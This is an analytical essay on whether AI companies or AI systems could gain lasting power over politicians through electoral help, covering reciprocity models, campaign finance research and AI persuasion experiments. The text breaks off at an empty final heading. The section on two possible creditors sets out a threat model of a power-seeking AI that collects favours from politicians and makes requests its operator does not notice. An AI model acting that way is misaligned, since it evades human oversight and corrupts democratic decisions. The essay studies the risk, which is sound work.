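# Could AI Systems or Their Operators Gain Power Through Favours Owed by Politicians?

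## The question and the terms it needs

Politicians need help to win elections, and the donors, trade unions, newspaper owners and campaign consultants who have long provided it often want something afterwards. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now provide help too. They spend money on elections, and campaigns use their products to write messages and reach voters. The question is whether such help gives an AI company, or even an AI system, lasting power over the politicians who received it.

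In an invented case, a candidate for the US House of Representatives runs her campaign on tools from an AI company, which sells her its newest software at the ordinary price some months before her opponent can get it. The software drafts her messages, picks out the voters most likely to respond and answers their questions by text. She wins by 600 votes out of 300,000. A year later her committee takes up a bill that would require outside tests of AI models before release, and the company asks her to strike the requirement. Nobody signed anything or mentioned the bill during the campaign.

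The company here is a supplier, meaning someone who gives a politician electoral advantage (anything that raises a candidate's chance of winning). It hopes to use a favour owed, which is an unwritten expectation that a politician will repay past help with a decision, a contract, access or protection. If she strikes the requirement, the company had leverage over her only if she would otherwise have left it in. Either way, one amendment from one member is a small gain. The company's leverage would be durable if it could come back next year with another request and its hold survived a change in her office, party or circumstances.

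### Clientelism and its reversal

The closest body of research concerns clientelism, the exchange of particular benefits for political support. Usually the patron is a politician who offers cash, a job, medicine or a word with an official, and the client is a voter who needs these things and offers a vote in return. Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, a review of the field, found no generally accepted definition but four elements that many definitions share: a personal tie between two people, a bargain in which each gives because the other does, unequal status, and repetition. The bargain separates clientelism from ordinary favouritism, in which a politician might send money to farmers regardless of how they voted.

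The two sides of the bargain rarely deliver at the same moment, so each needs some way to check on the other and punish a broken promise, which is hard under a secret ballot. Politicians often turn to brokers, go-betweens who deliver votes and expect a reward. *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity* (Finan and Schechter, 2011) describes how candidates in Paraguay hire respected villagers to offer their neighbours money and other aid in return for a promised vote. Voters also put pressure on politicians. Finan and Schechter quote the head of a municipal legislature, who complained that families ask for work or help with bills, "virtually force you to perform", and withhold their votes if you fail.

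The invented case reverses the usual roles. The company has the resource the candidate needs, so the company is the patron and the politician is the client, and later the debtor. But this reversal may last only until election day. Once she takes office, she has what the company wants, and the company has already done its part of the bargain.

Hicken notes that patrons can punish clients who default by shunning them or cutting off their benefits, whereas a client acting alone generally cannot force a patron to keep a promise. A company that still has something to withhold after the election can go on acting as a patron, but one with nothing left to withhold is more like a voter who has cast his ballot and is waiting for the job he was promised. Unlike a vote-buyer, such a company can often see whether it got what it asked for, because legislators' recorded votes are public, though it can do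 so less often when a clause is quietly dropped in committee.

Strict exchange may be uncommon even where researchers have looked for it. According to *The third wave of studies on clientelism in Latin America*, a critical review of later work, Hicken and Nathan concluded in 2020 that recent studies give the impression that clientelism with a clear and repeated quid pro quo (one thing given for another) is very rare.

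### Five reasons to do what the supplier wants

Suppose the new member does strike the testing requirement. She could have any of five reasons, or several at once.

She may be grateful and repay the help because she feels obliged to, even when nothing more can come of it. Economists call this intrinsic reciprocity. *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (Sobel, 2005) defines it as a willingness to give up some material gain to benefit someone who has been kind, or to harm someone who has been unkind.

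A politician may repay a company's help because she hopes for more at the next election, or because she fears the company will back her opponent or spend money attacking her. Both are forms of instrumental reciprocity, which means repaying help in order to receive more of it or to avoid punishment. Even a purely selfish politician could act this way.

She may depend on the company. If her next campaign will run on its software, which holds her supporter lists and two years of message history, she needs the service to continue whether or not she feels indebted to the company.

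Finally, she may have agreed with the company all along. Perhaps she told voters that testing rules would hold back American firms, and the company chose to work with her because of that. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this kind of support as a normal part of democracy in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), a case about limits on campaign donations. It reasoned that people support candidates who share their beliefs and interests, and can expect those candidates to be responsive once elected.

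All five reasons lead to the same amendment, so an outsider who sees the help and then the amendment cannot tell which reason was at work. Sobel warns that people can usually construct a "just-so" story for any single observation from their preferred kind of explanation. Hicken raises the same difficulty about clients, whose obedience may be willing or forced. Repeated dealings make the problem worse, since every repayment also helps to secure the next favour. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, tried to separate the motives by having people play two rounds of a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. Some players knew in advance that they would meet again, while for others the second round was a surprise. The players expected their partners to repay for strategic reasons.

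The reasons do come apart if one knows more than the bare sequence of events. Sobel's own example is an executive who sabotages his company after it fires him. If he does it to improve his future prospects, he should bother less as he gets older and has less future to protect. If he does it out of resentment, his age should not matter, but it should matter whether his boss had any choice. The same reasoning carries over to politicians:

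- A member who is about to retire for good has little to hope for or fear from a supplier. If she still repays, gratitude or agreement is the likelier explanation.
- A member who stops cooperating as soon as a rival firm offers the same service was probably acting on hope or dependence.
- A member who took the company's side before it ever helped her gives no evidence of leverage when she takes it again.

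Laboratory evidence gives some reason for caution about how much weight to give gratitude. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) had people play a game of indefinite length in which they could accept a loss to benefit someone else. The players' sacrifices broadly fitted forward-looking self-interest, although past kindness also had a subtler effect. These results may not carry over to legislators, who, unlike the players, may owe others their jobs.

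The five reasons also differ in how long they can last. Gratitude belongs to one politician, who may consider the debt settled after one repayment. Hope lasts while the supplier can provide something valuable at the next election that nobody else offers. Fear lasts while the threat is believable, but the past favour hardly matters then, because a company rich enough to unseat a member can frighten members it never helped. Dependence seems most likely to give lasting leverage, because a party or a government office can go on needing a system after the politician who first bought it has left. But dependence also fades if switching to another system is easy.

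A politician's prior agreement with a company gives the company no leverage over her. A company that helps like-minded candidates win may still change the law by changing who sits in the legislature, without changing how any politician votes. This influence over elections gives the company no claim on a politician who later changes her mind.

US campaign finance law covers very little of this. In *McCutcheon* the Supreme Court said that regulation may not target the "general gratitude" a candidate feels towards supporters, or the access that support may bring. On June 30, 2026 it struck down limits on what parties spend in coordination with their own candidates. The Federal Election Commission's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court now accepts only one reason for restricting campaign money, preventing quid pro quo corruption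 or its appearance, and rejects "undue influence" as a ground. An explicit trade of a contribution for an official act is quid pro quo corruption, but the invented case, as described, probably is not. Researchers measuring how often such cases happen therefore cannot expect to find many of them in court records.

### What AI operators can supply

An operator is the company, group or person that builds, owns or directs an AI system. The most familiar thing it can supply is money, which works the same way whether it comes from an AI company or anyone else. In the United States, much of this money goes through super PACs, which are committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. AI companies and their investors used super PACs in the 2026 midterms.

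Operators can also supply campaign software, voter targeting and strategic advice. Some of this is already routine. In September 2026, Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) cited a Washington Post count of 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for a subscription from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, even though leading AI companies limit campaign use. A subscription that an opponent can also buy hardly seems like a favour, but early or exclusive access, as in the invented case, could be one.

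Of the things AI could supply to politicians, persuasion has attracted the most concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as using communication, such as argument or emotional appeal, to change someone's beliefs. It distinguishes this from manipulation, which changes beliefs or behaviour without the person's full awareness. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages in autumn 2026, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

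Operators also control how chatbots answer voters' questions about candidates and issues, and campaigns do not have to pay for those answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to owning a newspaper. Whoever makes the cheapest or most widely used model could sway attitudes through the information the model selects, and users might not notice, since they did not choose a partisan source. This is an odd basis for favours, because a candidate will feel no gratitude if she does not know that the answers helped her, and may worry about future answers if she does.

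Advice can continue after an election. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use advanced systems internally, describes governments that come to rely on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations, so that political power builds up in the companies that control it. In that account, the companies gain power through this dependence even if nobody has done anyone a favour.

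### Two possible creditors

The creditor in all these examples is an operator, and the most obvious favour for it to want is friendlier regulation. Regulatory capture is a state in which public rules or their enforcement serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define the term strictly. An industry's gain from a rule is not enough to show capture, since rules made for good public reasons also benefit some people. Someone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Capture must also be consistent or repeated. In the invented case the company certainly acted, but a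 single amendment does not meet that last condition, and whether the request caused the amendment depends on which of the five reasons motivated the member.

The other possible creditor is an AI system acting for goals of its own. Writers on AI safety use the term power-seeking when a system pursues influence or resources as a means to its other goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that the system need not want power as a person might, and that a human who uses AI to gain power is a separate concern. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, likewise distinguish power-seeking from political power in the everyday sense. A power-seeking system could still seek political power if politicians were useful to its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI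 beyond human control that persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. AI systems might also gain power without any single identifiable bargain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its routes to loss of control a gradual build-up of economic, cultural and governmental influence in AI systems.

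Judging this possibility requires a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about and what it would require. In one possible model, an AI system that collects favours helps a candidate win. She comes to believe that she owes something to the system, or needs it, rather than the company that runs it. The system then makes a request that its operator does not notice or does not stop. She grants the request, which weakens human control over the system. The company in the invented case needs far less, because it already has lobbyists, a bank account and a name that the member knows.

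### Four tests

Whichever creditor is in view, a claim that electoral help produces durable leverage has to survive four tests.

1. Is the help valuable? A margin of 600 votes makes it tempting to credit the software, but the same margin would let a hundred volunteers or a rainy afternoon claim the credit. What counts is how much the help raised the chance of winning, and how much the politician believes it did.
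2. Is it hard to get elsewhere? If three other firms sell equally good tools, the member can refuse the company's request and switch. A supplier that gives the same help to both sides has no advantage to sell.
3. Can repayment be enforced? The supplier has to see whether the politician delivered and have some way to make refusal costly. A politician who looks only to the future repays when what she stands to lose by refusing exceeds the cost of repaying, and for a legislator that cost may include angry voters and bad press.
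4. Does the claim outlast a change of office? Members retire, lose, switch committees and fall out with their parties. A software system that the whole party uses may stay in place when they go, but a personal debt probably will not. If the member in the invented case loses her seat after one term, the person who beats her owes the company nothing and may well remember which side it helped.

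## A model of when a politician repays a supplier

When the company in the invented case asks for its amendment, the new member already has her 600 votes, and she will keep them whatever she does about the testing requirement. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might gain from trading help now for a favour later, but the side that receives first cannot bind itself to deliver. Candidates who hire vote brokers run the same risk, since a broker can take the money and work for someone else.

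A company and a candidate cannot sign a contract the way two businesses in this position would. Kroszner and Stratmann (2000), in *Congressional Committees as Reputation-building Mechanisms*, note that interest groups cannot enforce contracts with legislators, because an agreement to pay a fee for a service would count as bribery. McChesney (2002), in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, explains that no court will award damages against a politician who breaks such a promise, so the parties have to find other ways to make each other keep the bargain.

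The company could hold back its help until after the vote on the bill, but then the member would have to trust a company that already had its amendment. Or it could give the help in instalments, so that she never has all of it. A software licence that comes up for renewal every year has this effect, though largely unintentionally. But instalments work only while there are more to come, so a lot depends on how much a politician will do to keep the relationship going.

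### The repayment condition

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studied bargains of this kind between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. He asked what the two could credibly promise each other if no court would enforce it. Roughly, he found that a promised reward is credible only if it is no larger than what the person promising it would lose if the relationship ended. If a firm promises a bonus of 10 but the relationship is worth only 6 to it, the firm will keep the bonus and let the worker leave.

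The same reasoning gives a condition for a politician who is already in office when her supplier asks for a favour. Four quantities matter:

- c is what the favour costs her, in lost votes, effort, bad press or her own dislike of the policy.
- g is the pull of gratitude, meaning how much cost she would accept just to repay past kindness.
- δ (delta) is the chance that the relationship continues: that she runs again and the supplier is still there to help.
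- n is what she would lose at the next election if the supplier withdrew.

If she refuses, she avoids the cost c. If she grants the favour, she pays c, but she satisfies her sense of obligation, which is worth g to her, and keeps the supplier's future help. That help is worth n if the relationship continues and nothing if it does not, so on average it is worth δ times n. She does at least as well by granting the favour when

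c ≤ g + δn

The value n need only cover the next election, because each later round of help brings another favour to repay. Suppose the supplier offers help worth n at every election, the politician loses c each time she returns the favour, and gratitude is left out. If she keeps the bargain, she loses c now and gains n − c in each later round, with a chance δ that each round follows the one before. Those later gains add up to δ(n − c)/(1 − δ). She keeps the bargain if this sum is at least c, which simplifies to c ≤ δn, the same limit as before.

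Past help enters this condition only through g. If the member feels no gratitude, she considers only what the supplier can do for her or to her next time, so it makes no difference whether the software won her 600 votes or 60,000. Retirement sets δ to zero and leaves only g. Fong's *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress* finds that g is above zero for legislators.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose winning the next election is worth 100 to the member, so each percentage point on her chance of winning is worth 1. The company's tool adds 3 percentage points to the chance of winning for whichever candidate uses it. Each candidate uses one tool, and the member loses whatever the opponent gains. Let δ be 0.8 and g be 0.

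Suppose first that anyone can buy a rival tool that adds 2 points. While the company works for the member, she gets 3 points from its tool and her opponent gets 2 from the rival one, so she is 1 point ahead. If she refuses the favour and the company leaves the race, both candidates use the rival tool and she loses her 1-point lead. So n is 1, and the most she will bear is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the company works for her opponent instead, the opponent gets 3 points and she gets 2. She has gone from 1 point ahead to 1 behind, so n is 2 and the limit is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

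Without the rival tool, the company's help puts her 3 points ahead. If the company leaves, her lead falls to zero, so n is 3 and the limit is 2.4. If it moves to her opponent, she ends up 3 points behind, so n is 6 and the limit is 4.8.

| Rival tool | What the company does if she refuses | Her advantage before and after | n | Highest cost she will bear (0.8 × n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 points | Leaves the race | +1 to 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
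| Adds 2 points | Moves to her opponent | +1 to −1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| None | Leaves the race | +3 to 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| None | Moves to her opponent | +3 to −3 | 6 | 4.8 |

A limit of 0.8 means that she will strike the testing requirement if doing so lowers her chance of re-election by no more than 0.8 points, or has another effect that she minds no more than that. That limit is high enough for an obscure clause but probably not for one that her local paper has written about. The highest limit is six times the lowest, although the company's tool is equally good in every row. If the rival tool also added 3 points, all the limits would be zero.

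The company could get more than this for a single favour if it promised to ask for nothing afterwards. Free help worth 1 at every later election adds up to 4 when δ is 0.8, so even in the first row the politician would accept a one-off loss of up to 4. But she would have to believe that the company would keep its promise even after finding her useful.

The doubling from the threat to change sides follows *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013). In its model, an interest group makes its donations depend on what both candidates do. If the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses, it gets as much support from her as a $12,000 donation without a threat would buy, and it keeps the $10,000. In a close race, the group may get support from both candidates without paying either, by threatening each with a donation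 to the other.

Chamon and Kaplan, however, assume away the commitment problem: in their model, candidates can bind themselves on the group's issue and the group will do what it has announced. Their result therefore shows how much a threat adds if the politician believes it. In the invented case, she might well doubt that the company would help her opponent. The company may dislike his other policies, he may have no chance of winning, or his staff may not want software from a firm that worked for the other side last time. If she thinks the company is equally likely to move to her opponent or to go on helping her as before, the highest limit falls from 4.8 to 2.4.

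### Which way the leverage runs

Researchers have long disagreed about why anyone gives money to politicians. Each explanation implies something different about δ and n, and so about who has the stronger position.

Snyder (1990), in *Campaign Contributions as Investments*, modelled donors as investors who buy favours from politicians in a simple asset market. The model relates the amount a candidate receives from these investors to the value of the favours she has promised and her chance of winning. A favour worth $100,000 from a candidate with a 60 percent chance of winning is worth about $60,000 in advance, because she cannot deliver it if she loses. Data from races for open US House seats between 1980 and 1986 supported the model. Snyder (1992), in *Long-Term Investing in Politicians; Or, Give Early, Give Often*, showed that contributions persist over time, which he interpreted as a sign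 of lasting relationships between donors and politicians.

In such a relationship δ is high, which helps a supplier. But the supplier can also lose what it has put into the relationship. A company that has helped one member for ten years has as much reason to fear her retirement or a change in her views as she has to fear losing its help. The side that can more easily replace the other should have the leverage, and a company can hardly replace the only member with a deciding vote on its bill.

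A second line of work gives reasons to doubt that these relationships matter much. In *Commitment and the campaign contribution contract*, McCarty and Rothenberg (1996) tested whether legislators enforce unwritten bargains. If a legislator did, they reasoned, a group that had treated her badly in an election she won, for instance by backing her opponent, would have to pay at the next election to regain her favour. They examined roughly 115,000 decisions that large corporate, labour and trade political action committees (PACs) made about contributing to long-serving members of Congress between 1977 and 1986. PACs raise money and give it to candidates. They found that legislators were barely willing to punish anyone, and concluded that the evidence for credible commitment was weak.

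This finding could mean that a supplier has more leverage or less. If politicians forgive groups that worked against them, a company risks little by switching its support to their opponents, which makes its threat to do so more believable. But if neither side treats its dealings as a relationship with rules, a legislator may not expect to lose much by refusing a request. McCarty and Rothenberg tested whether legislators punish groups, whereas n depends on whether groups punish legislators, which groups might do even if legislators don't punish them.

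Kroszner and Stratmann are more optimistic about unwritten bargains, at least inside congressional committees. Members of a standing committee deal with the same industries repeatedly, so each side can learn whether the other keeps its word. Kroszner and Stratmann studied contributions from competing financial firms to members of the House Banking Committee and found patterns consistent with this account. The two results may be compatible, since a bargain that fails across Congress as a whole could still hold where a few firms and members deal with each other on one subject for years. The member in the invented case sits on the right committee, but she is in her first term, so the company has no record to judge her by.

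Another possibility is that donors give mostly to take part in politics, not to buy policy. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) argues this, although Snyder had earlier modelled contributions as investments. The title refers to an old puzzle about why donors don't spend far more if money buys policy, given how much is at stake. The US sugar industry, for example, gave about $2.8 million in the 1998 election cycle and gained over $1 billion from federal sugar policy in 1998 alone. If the paper is right, money gives a supplier very little leverage, although software or voter data could be different.

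Chamon and Kaplan explain the same puzzle by arguing that most of the pressure comes from money that donors never spend. Eleven sugar PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that each could legally give one candidate. Together they could have threatened every winner of a House seat with giving $110,000 to her opponent. Across 435 seats, that comes to $48 million in threats, about 40 times what the industry's PACs gave in House races. The industry can threaten everyone with the same reserves only because it expects almost nobody to refuse, since a PAC with $10,000 can carry out its threat against only one member. A software company would be less constrained, since it can license the same product to a hundred challengers. Chamon and Kaplan also point out that the legal limit does not apply to independent spending, the kind super PACs do.

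Their evidence comes from House elections between 1984 and 1990. PACs that divided their money between the parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mostly to candidates who won easily. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts the first pattern, while standard models do not. The second would also appear if donors just wanted to be on good terms with the likely winner.

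Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024), in *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*, observed something close to n. They identified the 1,000 largest donors in each US House election cycle from 2008 to 2018 and studied what happened to candidates after 278 of these donors died. A donor's death ends their support permanently, for reasons unrelated to the politician's actions, and the donor cannot move to her opponent. The candidate's chance of winning later elections fell by about 2.8 percentage points on average, and by considerably more in close races. The size of the donor's own contributions did not explain the effect, which seemed to come from losing other donors, political committees and social contacts that the donor had brought.

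If donors were only taking part in politics, or only making threats, their deaths should do a politician little harm and might even help her. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that large donors provide real help, much of it invisible in the official records. The loss of 2.8 points, which occurred even though candidates could look for replacement donors, is the most useful number available for the repayment condition. With δ at 0.8, a loss of that size would make it worthwhile for a politician to repay with favours that lose her up to about 2.2 points. A software company may be easier to replace than a rich person with a large circle of friends.

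While the donor was alive, about half of the legislators also sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned. After the donor died, roughly three quarters of that group stopped. Some would have stopped anyway, since legislators move on to other subjects. Others may have stopped because nobody was calling to explain the donor's problems any more, which has nothing to do with repayment. Still, the drop is hard to explain if legislators feel a lasting personal debt and keep repaying it to the donor's businesses.

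### When the politician does the squeezing

McChesney argues that many payments to politicians are rent extraction, in which politicians threaten to take away what a firm already has and accept money to leave it alone. Economists use the word rent for returns that people obtain through politics instead of through the market, and they usually describe firms as paying politicians to create rents for them, for example by keeping out competitors. In all the accounts above, too, the supplier wants something that the politician may or may not provide.

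McChesney's example is a proposed tax of one dollar on a six-pack of beer. The tax would raise prices and cut sales, so brewers would pay up to their expected loss to avoid it. If Congress passes the tax, the money goes to the Treasury, but if legislators drop it in return for contributions, the money goes to their own campaigns. McChesney reports that legislators' names for such proposals include "milker bills" and, in Illinois, "fetcher" bills, because they fetch contributions from the people they would hurt. He set out the argument at length in his 1997 book *Money for Nothing*. According to Sidak's review essay, *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, the book's central claim is that legislators and regulators enrich themselves by taking a share of the private wealth they refrain from expropriating.

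Politicians can extract payments more easily when their victims are organised. A politician who threatened every American with a one-dollar tax could not collect payments from 285 million people to drop it. Gun owners are also numerous and scattered, but the National Rifle Association gathers their money, and McChesney thinks its existence protects them from bans and also guarantees that politicians will keep threatening bans. A few large AI companies with a lot to lose from new rules would be even easier to approach.

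In the invented case, the company thinks it built up credit with the member and spent it on the amendment. On this view, she may think the company was helping her from the start to protect itself from what she might do, and that she can get more help by putting the testing requirement back into next year's bill. The repayment condition would then apply to the company, which has to decide how much help to give to prevent that. The help came a year before the bill, which counts somewhat against this reading, but a company can anticipate regulation.

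A weakness in McChesney's evidence is that a bill can attract contributions and then die without any extraction, since most bills die and some sponsors believe in theirs. He concedes that the payments alone do not show whether the politician is extorting the firm or the firm is buying a favour. He also uses the theory to argue against limits on campaign contributions, which he thinks would stop firms from paying to block harmful laws. Still, he seems right that a company's payment to a politician is weak evidence of which of them has more power over the other.

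### Doubt, competing claims, exposure and retaliation

The worked example assumed that both sides knew exactly what the tool was worth. In practice the member does not know whether it added 3 points or none. If she thinks both equally likely, she expects to lose 1.5 points without it. Her limit then falls from 2.4 to 1.2 in the case where no rival exists and the company would simply leave the race. Suppliers therefore have a reason to exaggerate what they did, and politicians have a reason to credit their own appeal. Experiments on AI persuasion can narrow the range, but the member will act on her own estimate.

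She may also know things the supplier does not, such as how good a replacement she has lined up. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (*American Economic Review*, 2012) models how a principal behaves when only she knows her alternatives. If the politician is the principal and sets the terms, she gains by making her alternatives look poor. The supplier then believes she needs it and works hard for her, and she breaks her promise afterwards. If the supplier sets the terms, she talks up her alternatives to pay less. Either way, the supplier should be careful about taking her word for how much she depends on it.

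A trade union, two large donors and the county party will also claim credit for her 600 votes, and she cannot be as grateful to each of the five as if it alone had won her the election. Their requests may also conflict. Suppose the union wants to keep the testing requirement, and she would lose 2 points that nobody else could supply if it withdrew its support. With the same δ of 0.8, she now loses 1.6 by striking the requirement, in addition to whatever she loses from angry voters. If her limit is 2.4, those voters can take away only another 0.8 before she refuses the company.

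The risk of publicity gives the politician more to lose by repaying. If there is one chance in ten that voters hear about the company's request, and the story would take 10 points off her chance of re-election, repaying lowers that chance by an extra 1 point on average. That is already above the lowest limit in the example. But secrecy can also help keep both sides to a bargain. Once both have done something they would hate to see made public, each can hurt the other by talking, even if the company's software becomes worthless.

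The politician can also retaliate. A supplier that withdraws its help loses a customer and any smaller favours she might have granted later, and it makes an enemy in the legislature if she wins anyway. It may still carry out the threat to show other politicians that its threats are credible. A first-term member can do little to a large company by herself, but a committee chair can call its executives to testify, and a head of government can cancel its contracts. A supplier will therefore find it hardest to punish the politicians whose favours are most valuable.

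## Experiments on how much electoral advantage AI can supply

The worked example assumed, for illustration, that the company's tool added 3 percentage points to a candidate's chance of winning. Researchers have measured how far a conversation with a chatbot moves people's political opinions. It takes several steps to get from a change in opinion to a change in a candidate's chance of winning, and most of the effect disappears in those steps.

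### What a conversation does to opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for one side, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with a control group, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions about 40 to 50 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

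Lin and colleagues ran a test closer to an election, which *Nature* published in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of that remained a month later. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, roughly four times the effect of video ads in earlier experiments, according to Polskie Radio. In Canada and Poland, opponents of a candidate moved by up to 10 points, in samples that Scientific American puts at about 1,500 and 2,100 people. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about both candidates.

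The advantage over advertising is less certain than the fourfold figure suggests, because that figure compares chatbots with ads tested in other researchers' experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots and videos side by side on about 10,400 people and found them about equally persuasive. In one experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for a policy on college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. The chatbots ran on Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models might be more persuasive.

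Newer models do beat people at this task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. Campaign text messages are probably closer to this limited version, because few voters will read 300 words from a number they don't recognise.

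In the 2025 experiments, models persuaded best when told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but more of those facts were wrong. One version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right under that instruction and 78 percent under others. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims, since a model told to invent information persuaded no better. Vargiu and Nai add that in Lin's experiments the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. A candidate may feel less indebted to a supplier whose chatbot embarrasses her by telling voters falsehoods in her name.

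Elections also depend on who turns out to vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions under their own names after talking with an AI model. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already supported the cause. The versions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, so a campaign may need different tools to convert opponents and to mobilise supporters. Signing a petition straight after a conversation is much easier than voting weeks later.

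### What campaigns achieve with real voters

Older experiments in real campaigns found little lasting effect on how people vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) covers 40 existing field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some voters at random and left others alone, and nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact a few months before an election appeared to have some effect, but it wore off by Election Day, as Mother Jones noted in its account of the study.

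One exception is relevant to companies that sell campaign software. Working America, a canvassing organisation with ties to trade unions, ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters its canvassers could move, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Choosing the right voters to talk to may therefore matter more than choosing what to say to them. Tailoring the message seems to have little effect. In the 2025 British experiments, giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

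Conversations have also become cheap. In the newer work, Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing costs for each one. Finding voters who will talk is more expensive, a problem that survey experiments avoid by recruiting participants.

### From points on a scale to votes

A shift on a survey scale doesn't necessarily change a vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for the other one, and only people near the middle are likely to cross over. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). But these people had agreed to take part, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and no opposing campaign responded.

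The invented case gives a sense of how much of the effect might remain. Suppose the district has 500,000 adults and 60 percent of them vote, so 300,000 votes are cast. The member won by 600. Each voter who switches takes one vote from her opponent and gives one to her, so if the software switched at least 300 people, she would not have won without it.

Chen and colleagues measured reach by placing ads on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of 0.88 percent. The table assumes that every adult in the district sees such an ad. It also treats the policy experiment's effects, about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points five weeks later, as if they were changes in votes.

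| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the ad | Every adult | 500,000 |
| Have a conversation | 0.88% of those | 4,420 |
| Vote | 60% of those | 2,650 |
| Would switch if they voted at once | 13% of voters reached | 345 |
| Would still switch five weeks later | 5% of voters reached | 133 |
| Would switch outside a survey | 14% of the previous row | 19 |

The chatbot's effect would have been enough to win the seat if everyone had voted straight after the conversation, but the effect left five weeks later is well short of that. The last row comes from a survey in which Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would appear in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent. That discount may be too large here, because people who choose to talk with a chatbot probably pay more attention than people waiting for an online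 ad to end. But opinions about presidential candidates moved much less than opinions about college fees, and an opponent with his own chatbot would win back some of these voters.

At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, reaching the whole district this way would cost only about $16,000. But the campaign could not expect ten times the votes from spending ten times as much, because everyone would already have seen the ad. Chen and colleagues estimated a cost per vote of $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for video ads. This comparison favours chatbots because it assumes they keep their full survey effect while video ads keep only 1 percent of theirs, the lowest figure any expert gave. At the median figure of 14 percent, video ads would cost about $7 per vote.

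The repayment condition uses the chance of winning, so these results must be converted from votes. Suppose the race was forecast to be even, and the final margin in such races falls within 5 percentage points of the forecast about two times in three. Each extra point of margin then adds about 8 points to the chance of winning. Switching 133 voters adds 266 votes to the margin, or 0.09 percentage points, which raises her chance of winning by about 0.7 points. Switching 19 voters raises it by 0.1 points. By comparison, the death of a large donor lowered candidates' chances by about 2.8 points.

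A campaign could do better than this. With a lasting effect of 5 points, it would need conversations with 6,000 people who go on to vote, or 2 percent of the electorate in this race. A campaign that already has voters' phone numbers might manage that. It could also try to get 600 supporters to vote who would otherwise stay at home, a task to which the petition experiments suggest chatbots may be better suited. So AI persuasion can decide a very close race, but a campaign could rarely count on that beforehand.

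### How long a lead lasts

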